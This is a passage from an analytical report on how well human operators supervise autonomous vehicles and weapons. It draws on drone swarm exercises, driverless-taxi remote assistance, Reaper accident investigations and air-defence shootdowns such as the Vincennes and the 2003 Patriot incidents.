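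The overload was also concentrated in difficult periods. On 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles in the air as possible, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were above the threshold. The longest overload of the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day while the commander was trying to work around network and software faults. An average over many hours is therefore a poor guide to the operator's spare capacity in the minutes when they have to step in.

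Many of the small problems on 16 November cleared up without intervention. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) examines how often drones could not find a clear path. These blockages were most common just after a launch, when dozens of drones were leaving the same small area. But 195 of them lasted less than 30 seconds, because a blocked drone kept trying to plan a new route. The commander could nudge a drone upwards or stop its task, and did so early that day to impress the visitors, but would normally have waited.

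#### When vehicles and communications failed

On 17 November, the wind gusted to 28 miles per hour, conditions the team had never flown in. The commander launched the mission at 13:31, after a test with just two drones and a long series of network failures. Almost immediately, drones of one model, the 3DR Solo, began falling out of the sky.

The commander's display was not receiving data from the vehicles at the time. Colleagues asked for the drones to return, but the commander could not send the order until the data came back. At 13:37, about six minutes after the launch, the commander began trying to recall every Solo.

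This is a fairly good example of competent intervention in a nearly unforeseen event. Somebody noticed the problem, and the chosen action was suitable even though nobody knew why the drones were falling. The action came late because the link and the controls did not work when the commander needed them. The drones fell in an empty mock town and hurt no one, but six minutes would be far too long for most weapons.

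The other commander described a period when the data were at least 30 seconds out of date. The team kept assigning new tasks to vehicles although neither the commander nor the software had their current positions. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A display that lags by 30 seconds is harder to distrust than a frozen one because it still looks normal, yet a vehicle moving at 10 m/s is 300 m from where it appears to be.

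Fan-out also fell sharply when the commanders could not rely on the software to choose vehicles. On one shift, the software might assign real drones to tasks meant for simulated ones, which could have endangered safety staff in the launch area. The commander had to pick out vehicles by hand and felt "red lined". This raised the formula's interaction time for every vehicle at once. An operator's fan-out can drop from 100 to three or four when the automation fails.

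#### The people behind the single operator

Both commanders had helped develop the system and worked on it for four years, so they knew its weaknesses far better than an ordinary soldier would. Other people changed batteries, ran the software that passed on commands, watched for hazards and relayed messages.

The other team, from the arms company Northrop Grumman, brought 274 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the aim as having a single operator command more than 150 of them. The team's swarm commander worked with a swarm operator, a field operations officer and an engineer who monitored the vehicles' health, and eight or nine other people provided support. With 13 people, the team had about 21 vehicles per person, which is impressive but far from having one person run all 274.

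Neither team tested whether a commander could judge targets well. Printed tags that the robots could easily read stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition could increase the workload. In earlier exercises, they had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. There was no video inside buildings. Without useful video, a commander could recall a group of drones but could not check whether one had mistaken a civilian for a soldier.

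### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the largest fleets in which a few remote operators help many vehicles that move among the public. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, explained in 2024 how its remote assistance works. A typical case goes through these steps:

1. The car meets something it cannot interpret with enough confidence, such as traffic cones that might or might not close a lane. It sends a request for help, sometimes before it has to stop.
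2. A remote assistant receives the request and looks at video from the car's cameras, along with a computer image of what the car has detected.
3. The assistant answers a specific question, such as whether the road is closed, or suggests a path.
4. The car compares the answer with its own sensor data and decides how to proceed. The assistant does not steer or brake.
5. If the car still cannot continue, the company can send someone to move it.

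In this form of supervisory control, the machine usually initiates the request for human help. This greatly reduces the problem that Cummings and Mitchell found, because an assistant does not have to notice which of 40 cars is in trouble. It does not help when a car misjudges a situation with high confidence and sends no request.

#### Disclosed ratios

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, told CNBC in November 2023 that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that assistants were helping a car during 2% to 4% of its time on the road. If the time spent helping cars were the only limit, the formula would give a fan-out of 25 to 50. Cruise had more assistants than that required, so they would have been busy about 30% to 80% of the time. The spare capacity let them answer quickly when several requests came close together.

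The ratio is very different if it includes everyone who kept the cars running. The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, or somewhat fewer excluding cars that were parked or charging. Waymo's higher ratio suggests that its cars needed less help than Cruise's, though the companies may have counted differently.

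These figures are good evidence that one person can support dozens of vehicles in routine service. But almost all requests concern familiar problems such as roadworks and double-parked lorries, so the figures do not show how well an assistant handles a situation nobody planned for.

#### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) and reached about 7 miles per hour. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

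Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that the software had misclassified the collision as an impact on the car's side. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side impact. The car followed a preset fallback without waiting for a remote assistant to approve the movement.

If the car sped up and slowed down evenly, the dragging lasted about four seconds. In that time, an assistant who was already watching would have had to understand that a person was under the car and send a stop command. An assistant who was helping another car could not have stopped it in time. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision, which was a better remedy than hiring more assistants.

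### When many vehicles need help at once

Staffing based on average demand can fail badly when many requests arrive at once. Suppose each of a fleet's 100 vehicles needs two minutes of help every ten hours. That adds up to 200 minutes of work in 600, so one operator is busy a third of the time. If requests arrive at random, a vehicle waits an average of only 30 seconds for the operator.

The fan-out formula gives a limit of about 300 vehicles for this operator. But with 300 vehicles the operator would have no spare time, and if requests arrived at random, the queue would keep growing. Even with 270 vehicles, the average wait would be nine minutes.

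If all 100 vehicles asked for help at the same moment, one operator would need 200 minutes to deal with them. Ten operators would need 20 minutes, and the average vehicle would wait nine minutes for an operator. To help every vehicle immediately, the company would need 100 operators, roughly the number that Murphy and Burke's rule gives when payload specialists are left out.

| Operators for 100 vehicles | Share of an ordinary day spent helping | Time to clear 100 simultaneous requests |
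|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 200 minutes |
| 10 | 3.3% | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 0.7% | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 0.3% | 2 minutes |

Employing more people shortens the queue but leaves them with almost nothing to do on ordinary days, so they get little practice and probably find it hard to stay alert. A company can give them other work and call them in when demand rises, but then they need time to arrive and understand what is happening.

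The usual formulas depend on the vehicles' problems being independent of one another, as flat tyres are. But a software fault or a storm affects every vehicle exposed to it, and many unforeseen events come from shared causes like these.

#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the street, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

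Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where every driver must stop and take turns, and it said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many signals out at once, the requests backed up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

Each request was probably easy to answer. But suppose 500 cars ask for confirmation within the same few minutes, 50 assistants are free, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The last car waits about five minutes, and it may need to ask again at the next dark junction. The assistants could understand every situation and answer correctly, yet still be too late to keep the street clear.

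So only the scale of the power cut was unforeseen. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and would adapt them to the fleet's current size. It also planned to tell cars about a power cut directly so that they could proceed with less help. As with recalling every 3DR Solo, one person or one piece of software would deal with the shared cause, so nobody would have to answer the same question hundreds of times.

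The communications network can become a bottleneck too. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked a street in San Francisco's North Beach district. Cruise blamed heavy mobile phone traffic from a music festival elsewhere in the city for delaying its contact with the cars. Extra assistants would not have helped, because the requests and answers were held up in the network.

### How a weapon differs from a car

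A driverless taxi company can accept some delays because a car that can't handle a situation can usually stop. Stopping is not always safe, since the car may block a fire engine or stop on a railway crossing, but it normally gives a remote assistant minutes to respond. A missile cannot stop in the air, and a munition that has started its dive may leave its operator only a few seconds. A hovering drone can wait, but only until its battery runs low or someone shoots it down.

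A long queue leads to missed targets when operators are in the loop, and to some unchecked attacks when they are on the loop. A supervisor who can handle each weapon competently on its own may still fail to stop most of the weapons in a group.

A simple limit follows for operators who have to check weapons one at a time:

number of weapons = operators × time remaining / time per decision.

If five operators have 60 seconds before the weapons strike and need 15 seconds for each decision, they can check 20 weapons. With 40 weapons in the air, half would go unchecked. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the operators notice the problem immediately, never check the same weapon twice and have a link with no delay.

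An enemy can also create the surge deliberately. Driverless taxi companies have to cope with power cuts and festivals, but normally nobody is trying to confuse all their cars at once. An opposing army could place decoys where many drones will meet them at the same time, and jam the link while the requests are waiting. Average demand in peacetime exercises would then be a poor guide to how many operators the drones need.

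A single command that stops a whole group keeps weapons from queuing for the operator's attention, provided that stopping is safe for all of them and the command reaches them. It also stops attacks that would have been correct, so a commander under pressure may hesitate to use it. But as with disarming a mine, no one has to work out what went wrong first. Adams and colleagues still had only hypotheses about why the 3DR Solos had fallen when they published their study in 2023.

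## Accident records of remotely piloted aircraft

A Reaper normally has its own pilot and sensor operator, so problems do not queue up for its crew as they do when one person supervises a whole fleet. The US military has kept records of drone accidents since the 1980s, and the Air Force publishes investigations of its costliest ones. Several crews in these reports handled engine failure well, but crews did much worse when a display was misleading or when they took over an aircraft with their own controls set wrongly.

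### How many accidents involve human error

Early estimates of the share of accidents involving human factors varied widely. A 2003 Pentagon reliability study put it at 17%, and other studies put it between 34% and 51%, according to Aviation Today's *Input/Output* (2005). In March 2005, a US Air Force team led by Anthony Tvaryanas, a military physician, put it at 60% after finding human factors in 133 of 221 accidents from 1994 to 2003 in the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps.

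Much of the spread comes from what researchers count. The Tvaryanas team used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers mistakes at the controls but also fatigue, poor supervision and an organisation's policies. In *The Role of Human Causal Factors*, Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004) reviewed 56 US Army accidents and found human error in 18 (32%), but they applied their version of the same system only to accidents that the Army's records already attributed partly to human error. Excluding the 17 accidents for which the records gave no cause raises the share to 18 of 39, or 46%. Manning and colleagues describe their coding as somewhat subjective.

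Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, reviewed military accidents for the US Federal Aviation Administration. He kept the aircraft types separate because their controls differed so much. Some accidents had more than one cause, so the shares of accidents attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%.

| Drone | Service | Accidents | Human factors | Equipment failure |
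|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Army | 32 | 47% | 50% |
| Shadow | Army | 24 | 21% | 67% |
| Pioneer | Navy and Marine Corps | 239 | 28% | 65% |
| Predator | Air Force | 12 | 67% | 42% |

Williams's comparison, in which the Air Force looks worst, includes only 12 Predator accidents, all from the most serious category, while the Navy's list included minor mishaps with a brief description of each. With so few cases, the true Predator share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

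The Predator's control station probably also contributed to accidents. A pilot could not override the autopilot while it was engaged, and switching it off meant going through four menus. This took about seven seconds of the time available to respond, before the pilot could move the aircraft at all. One pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. In an analysis that Williams cites, Tvaryanas found that 89% of Predator accident reports discussed problems with the interface but only 44% named them as a cause, and a researcher could defend either figure as a measure of how often the interface contributed.

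*Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) examined 95 Predator mishaps and lesser incidents, 48 of which involved the crew. It traced most of the mishaps to organisational factors and technology. In 57% of the crew-related cases, the pattern fitted a failure to perceive what was happening around the aircraft. This supports the view that operators often fail because they don't notice a problem, before their skill at the controls matters.

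### Accidents per flight hour

Around 2011, the Air Force's lifetime mishap rates per 100,000 flight hours were 7.58 for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper. US Customs and Border Protection, which flew a few Reapers, had about 53 accidents per 100,000 hours between 2006 and 2010. This figure is much less reliable than the Air Force's because the agency flew so little that a handful of accidents produced it.

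Recent public figures are less complete. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024) reported that the Reaper fleet averages about 4.9 Class A mishaps a year, the category for destroyed aircraft and the costliest damage. The mishap rate would be slightly higher than in 2011 if the fleet flew 100,000 hours a year, but about a third of the 2011 rate if it flew 300,000. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) cites Air Force data showing that drone mishaps have risen overall since a low in 2018. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that Army mishap rates for the Shadow and the larger Gray Eagle also rose in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. Equipment failures still caused most of the Army's mishaps, but those involving human error had increased significantly.

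Even an exact accident rate would not measure how well crews step in, because it also depends on how often machines fail. So does the share of accidents that involve human error. Suppose a fleet has 60 accidents from equipment failure and 40 from human error. If engineers halve the equipment failures, the human share rises from 40% to 57%, even though the crews perform no worse than before.

### Landing by hand and by machine

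The early records allow a rough comparison between manual and automatic landings. The Shadow landed automatically, while the Hunter and the Pioneer were landed by a pilot who stood near the landing area and used a control box like one for model aircraft. When the drone flew towards the pilot, its left and right were the reverse of the pilot's.

| Drone | Landing method | Landing accidents counted | Share of all accidents |
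|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | By hand | 7 pilot errors | 22% |
| Pioneer | By hand | 46 pilot errors | 19% |
| Shadow | Automatic | 6 failures of the landing system | 25% |

The similar shares suggest that automation replaced one kind of landing accident with another, but they don't show whether it made landings safer, because Williams does not give the number of landings. If Shadows made three times as many landings as Hunters, the Hunter's pilots had 3.5 times as many accidents per landing as the Shadow's automatic system. If Shadows made a third as many landings, the automatic system had about 2.6 times as many accidents per landing as the pilots.

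The Shadow's operators were also badly placed to help when the automatic system failed. They could not see the landing, either directly or through the aircraft's sensors, and relied on an observer outside to tell them when the aircraft had touched down. An operator who took over in the last few seconds would have had to steer without any view of the landing.

### Six recent Reaper investigations

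The Air Force's recent reports describe individual crews in far more detail than the early studies could. In two of the six accidents below, the crew mishandled a machine fault. In another two, the crew caused most of the trouble, and in the remaining two, the crew did well but still lost the aircraft.

| Accident | First problem | Checklist | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, July 2022 | Control faults and false readings | Yes, but the crew misdiagnosed the fault | Shut down the engine, then tried to climb away | Aircraft destroyed |
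| Victorville, California, January 2023 | Crew missed a wrong gauge reading | Yes, for the preflight check | Called an abort too late, then cut the link in the air | $16.1 million in damage |
| Middle East, September 2023 | Generator failure | Yes, but the pilot did not follow it | Left the drone circling over the sea | Lost, though recoverable |
| Africa, February 2024 | Pilot missed a throttle step | Yes, for take-off | Added power too late | Aircraft destroyed |
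| Mediterranean, December 2024 | Propeller came loose from the engine | Several, for the symptoms | Worked through them, then ditched | Lost, with no crew fault found |
| Middle East, August 2025 | Damaged wire cut off the fuel | Yes | Tried to restart, then glided down | Forced landing, wreck demolished |

#### Crews who mishandled a fault

Air Force Times' *Pilot error blamed for July 2022 crash of Air Force Reaper* (2023) places the crash near an air base at Campia Turzii. Air Combat Command reported that one crew had control problems soon after take-off, worked through the right checklists and handed the drone back to the landing crew. The landing crew misdiagnosed the problem, which convinced the pilot that only a landing without the engine would work.

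The pilot had cut off the fuel and so had good reason to doubt the display showing that the engine was running. Investigators blamed pilot error, including focusing too narrowly. That is fair, but the false display made the error much easier to make. An earlier Predator crash near Creech Air Force Base in Nevada also combined a mechanical fault with misread instruments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Propeller Failure Cited as Cause in Predator Crash*.

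In September 2023, a Reaper pilot correctly diagnosed an electrical failure but still lost the aircraft. One of the drone's two electrical sources had failed. The other could power the essential flight systems for the flight home, but the satellite link was running on batteries. The crew's one vital task was to store a route home before the batteries ran out, so that the drone could fly it on its own.

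Instead, the pilot made many errors in the checklist and calculated the remaining flying time as if both sources had failed. The operations supervisor told the pilot to reset the generator, a step meant only for aircraft that crews judge unrecoverable. The supervisor then ordered a climb with the landing gear down, which slowed the drone and made it harder to reach a nearby base. The crew left the drone circling near a US ship, where it continued for more than two hours after the link failed, until it ran out of fuel. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that investigators concluded the crew could have saved the drone at any point before the batteries failed.

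In this case a preset machine behaviour would have worked, but the people in charge failed to set it. The fault was also familiar. In December 2014, a Reaper with the same kind of failure ran too low on battery power to lower its landing gear, and its crew ditched it in the mountains after 67 minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Failed Starter-Generator Caused Reaper Crash*.

#### Crews who caused the trouble

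The contractors flying the Reaper at Victorville were both qualified instructors. Before take-off, the crew missed that the gauge for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air read about 7 degrees instead of −1. Warnings sounded during the take-off run, and the sensor operator called for an abort. But the drone had already reached take-off speed, which the sensor operator had failed to call out. As the drone left the ground, the pilot told the sensor operator to cut the radio link. The drone climbed no higher than 18 feet before it hit the runway.

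Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A Reaper crash* attributes the accident mainly to the lost connection. When investigators tried the take-off in a simulator with the link left on, the drone still stalled and landed hard, but they kept control of it until it stopped on the runway. Such a test makes a finding of pilot error much stronger because it checks what would have happened without the error. But it shows only that recovery was possible, since the people in the simulator knew what was coming.

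The sensor operator's call and the pilot's order were both interventions, and the pilot's order turned a bad take-off into a wreck. Experiments rarely measure harm caused by an intervention.

In Africa in February 2024, a pilot started an automatic take-off without following the checklist step to move the throttle to 100%. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* explains that thrust fell when the automation handed over to manual control. The pilot had also switched the automation off lower than intended, and the aircraft was too low to recover by the time the throttle went forward.

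#### Crews who did well and still lost the aircraft

On 16 December 2024, a Reaper over the Mediterranean lost all engine torque within one second. Within half a minute, the pilot, in Missouri, pushed the throttle to full power, but it had no effect. The crew kept the aircraft under control, declared an emergency, turned towards the airport and picked an area clear of people for a forced landing. They then ran checklists for a failed engine controller and a faulty torque reading, scanned the aircraft for damage, and swapped workstations in case the fault was on the ground. After about 16 minutes, a warning of metal in the engine oil led them to shut down the engine and ditch the aircraft.

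U.S. Air Force investigators and the manufacturer later worked out from the data logs that the propeller had come loose from the engine. Two sensors had reported different speeds and both were correct, which is possible only if the two parts have separated. The crew chose a suitable action without this diagnosis. They protected people first and used the remaining altitude to test explanations, as an airliner crew would.

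In August 2025, the pilot was only covering a colleague's toilet break when the engine failed. The colleague returned to act as a safety observer, and another person came in to help with the radio and checklists. One aircraft in trouble thus occupied four people, one more than Murphy and Burke's rule gives for a drone with a camera. An organisation that staffs its control room for ordinary fan-out would not have these people to spare. Stall protection software also helped, activating twice as the drone glided close to its minimum speed.

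The August 2025 pilot had flown about 175 hours in the previous 90 days. The December 2024 pilot had flown only 11.5, but was an instructor with 259 hours in the simulator. An examiner had criticised the August pilot's prioritising and teamwork in July 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force report. Two cases are too few to test Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, especially as both crews had several minutes to respond and a checklist.

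Other Reaper crews have managed similar descents. After an unrecoverable fuel control failure in July 2016, one crew guided the aircraft to a controlled crash away from people and buildings, U.S. Air Force investigators found. Practising for such failures on a real aircraft is also risky. In February 2016 a pilot in Afghanistan crashed a working Reaper while rehearsing a landing without engine power, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Caused Reaper Crash*.

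The December 2024 report also gives some evidence on whether organisations learn from accidents. Engineers had long known that a small retaining ring in the gearbox wore out, and the engine's maker, Honeywell, began replacing it every 3,000 hours instead of every 6,000. Suspected failures fell for almost four years. The manufacturer thinks a worn ring most likely caused the December loss too, about halfway to its next replacement. Learning reduced this kind of accident but did not end it, as high reliability theorists would expect. The December loss does not test Perrow's claim about failures that combine, because it was an ordinary component failure.

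### Taking over with the controls set wrongly

Several drones crashed just as a person took control. A Predator crew did the steps of a handover between ground stations in the wrong order, switching off both the engine and the stabilization system. The aircraft dived and crashed. In November 2015, a second crew tried to take over a Reaper using a station that had not been calibrated for it. The drone went into reverse thrust and stalled, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Failure to Calibrate*. Throttle settings had a similar effect in August 2023 and February 2024.

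The people taking over unintentionally changed what the aircraft was doing. Better attention would help, but designers can also prevent the problem. Engineers in chemical plants use bumpless transfer, which matches the new controller's settings to the machine's current state before control changes hands. A ground station could block a handover if the new operator's throttle was at idle while the engine was not, with an override for emergencies.

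A test crew flying an Altair, a relative of the Reaper, had more luck. The engine stopped when control passed to a station with a fuel switch in the wrong position, but the aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine.

### Accidents close to the unforeseen

None of the six Reaper accidents was clearly unforeseen in the sense used here. For example, engineers already knew of chafed wires in the fuel control unit. Williams describes three older accidents that come closer to being unforeseen.

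- In December 1999, a Global Hawk, a large and highly automated surveillance drone, landed at an alternate airport. A software bug had put a taxi speed of 155 knots into its mission plan. When the crew told it to taxi, it sped up, ran off the runway and broke its nose gear.
- In November 2000, damaged antennas caused a hovering Fire Scout's altimeter to read 2 feet when the helicopter was at about 500. The crew sent the command to land. The helicopter descended two feet, its software registered a landing, and it shut off its engine in the air.
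- A Shadow crew sent a command to stop the engine of a drone damaged on landing, but its broken antenna could not receive it. The crew then took control of a second Shadow that was about to land. The ground station was still sending the old command, so the second drone's engine stopped and it crashed too.

The operators in these cases gave commands that would normally have been safe, but the software's response to them led to accidents. The Global Hawk crew did not know the speed in the plan, and the Shadow crew had no clear sign that the old command was still active. Williams also faults the Shadow crew for skipping checklist steps that might have prevented the second crash. Once the trouble started, all three crews had very little time to work out what was happening, whereas the Altair crew had time because their aircraft was high up.

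Williams attributes the Global Hawk accident to human factors because the planning process was complicated. Navy investigators blamed the Fire Scout crash on human error because people had damaged the helicopter's antennas while handling it on the ground. Neither finding implies that the operator on duty responded badly to a surprise.

### The Uruzgan strike

A crew can also make a terrible decision when the aircraft works properly, and accident statistics do not include such cases. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada watched three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on live video for more than three hours. Video analysts in Florida reported possible children, but the crew played this down. A ground commander relied on the crew's descriptions and approved a helicopter attack that killed as many as 23 civilians. Major General Timothy McHale, who led a US Army investigation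 of the attack, criticised the crew's reporting as inaccurate and unprofessional.

No software chose the target. The crew had hours of video, a working link and colleagues who raised doubts, but they interpreted what they saw as the threat they expected. Time and direct human control therefore do not guarantee that a crew will judge a target correctly. The case does not show how often crews misjudge targets, since strikes that operators stop after spotting civilians get far less publicity.

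### What accident files leave out

The US military classifies accidents mainly by cost. In the early 2000s, the Army's most serious class started at $1 million and its least serious at $2,000. An emergency that ends in a safe landing may cost nothing and so never enter the accident database. Williams knew about the Altair's restart only because somebody told him. *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a NASA publication, notes a lack of data on minor drone incidents, which are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes.

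Accident records omit the aircraft that crews save, so they can make crews look much worse than they are. Suppose crews face 100 emergencies, 20 of them hopeless, and handle 90% of both the recoverable and the hopeless ones well. They save 72 aircraft and lose eight recoverable ones through mistakes. They also lose all 20 hopeless ones, two of which they handle badly. The records then contain 28 accidents, ten of them (36%) with crew errors, although crews made errors in only 10% of the emergencies.

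Selection bias also explains why competent crews in the files so often seem powerless. If the December 2024 or August 2025 crew had restarted its engine, there would probably have been no public report.

Accident records are even less detailed for cheap drones. Williams notes that the military investigates most drone accidents in less detail than crewed ones because the aircraft cost less. Manning and colleagues found 11 Army reports stating that the operator had spent no time on duty and had not slept in the previous 24 hours, and they treated these entries as errors. Small attack drones cost far less than the aircraft in these records, and an army that expects to lose them has little reason to investigate each loss.

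White reports that roughly 40 Reapers have crashed since the United States increased hostilities with Iran in 2025, and that most were brought down by enemy fire. Accident boards do not normally investigate shootdowns, so the public files contain little about how crews respond to unexpected enemy attacks.

The label "pilot error" also needs careful interpretation. A public Air Force investigation is a legal inquiry, conducted partly to preserve evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action. The service keeps much of its separate safety investigations confidential. An investigator who knows that the engine was off can easily see which reading the pilot should have believed, but the pilot had only seconds to choose between conflicting signs. Manning and colleagues argue that human error almost always has underlying causes, such as fatigue, poor training or badly designed controls.

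"Pilot error" can still be the right label. In a September 2023 accident, the pilot had a correct diagnosis, a checklist that would have worked and enough time to use it. Even then, investigators knew from a training simulation that the pilot was slow to recognise and manage emergencies, and the Air Force had returned the pilot to duty after retraining.

The Air Force could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how many engine failures, generator failures and bad handovers its crews face each year, alongside the number of aircraft they lose. The near-miss repository proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill would be a start, if crews report emergencies that end well.

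## Investigations of air defence crews who shot down friendly or civilian aircraft

An air defence crew may have one minute to decide whether a symbol on a screen is an incoming missile, whereas the Uruzgan crew had hours to study three vehicles. They risk killing the crew of a friendly aircraft if they fire, and being killed by a real missile if they don't. Official investigators have reconstructed several engagements in which crews made the wrong choice.

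Air defence crews rely heavily on a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or ground station sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. A reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. If there is no reply, the aircraft may be an enemy, or there may be a fault in the aircraft or the sending station.

| Case | What the machine showed | What the crew believed | What could have corrected them | Time available |
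|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An aircraft climbing | An Iranian fighter was diving towards the ship | Comparing altitude readings | About four minutes |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | A missile heading for the battery | The same | Waiting, an IFF reply, or a better link to headquarters | About one minute |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A missile was coming, and the launchers would only get ready | Knowing that the battery was in automatic mode | Short, but the exact time is unclear |
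| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Unidentified aircraft | Cruise missiles were attacking | Other data that showed friendly jets | About a minute between the two launches |

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes a crew under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier.

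Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported a descending F-14 fighter. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) offers two explanations. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so sailors had to work it out in their heads or on paper by comparing readings from different moments. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have received accurate readings, but for the Navy aircraft.

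Navy and congressional investigators put more weight on stress and on the crew's tendency to fit the evidence to the attack they expected. These explanations are compatible, since a person under stress is more likely to misread an awkward display. Either way, the system had the correct altitude and people decided to fire, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

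During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

#### The Tornado

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew came to destroy it:

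1. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. They also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft used.
2. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The pilot and navigator did not know about it.
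3. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have.
4. The screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF query got no reply.
5. The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

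If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew might not have survived the wait. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

FlightGlobal reports that the newly trained operators were also monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that their unit had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. That success probably made the next missile symbol more convincing. According to an article on The Cove, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was classified as a missile. This can be consistent with the one-minute figure, because the three minutes include the interceptor's flight and perhaps some time before the crew had to choose.

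#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch. According to Hawley, they had units leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, this arrangement failed:

1. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Ding explains that such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft.
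2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired it.
4. The interceptor reached the area and searched for its target with its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile, but there was a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit it and killed the pilot.

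Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. He also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this recommendation relied on hindsight, because the board already knew which evidence mattered.

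A press report in the AI Incident Database gives a slightly different version, based on a summary by US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the war. In that version, a battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and notified a coordination centre, which made the same mistake. The centre's agreement may have reassured everyone, but it was weak evidence of a missile if both were looking at similar false data.

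This shootdown comes closest to an unforeseen event of any in this section. Engineers could have anticipated the radar interference, but commanders had improvised the standby arrangement within the previous ten days. Crews had little chance to train for an order that sounded like an instruction to prepare but had the effect of a command to fire.

The Army later replaced the arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, which, when on, requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, as Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). This design change fixed the trap, because operators no longer have to remember that "ready" means "fire".

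#### Why trusting the screen was dangerous

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. But it found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks better than it suited this war, in which crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

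With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, a large share of alarms can be false even if the software is very accurate. Suppose it wrongly labels one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would show about four false missiles. If there were also nine real ones, about 31% of all missile symbols would be false (4.1/13.1). If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one symbol in 200 would have been false. It is therefore reasonable to trust the screen during a mass attack, but dangerous to do so when there are only a few missiles among many friendly aircraft.

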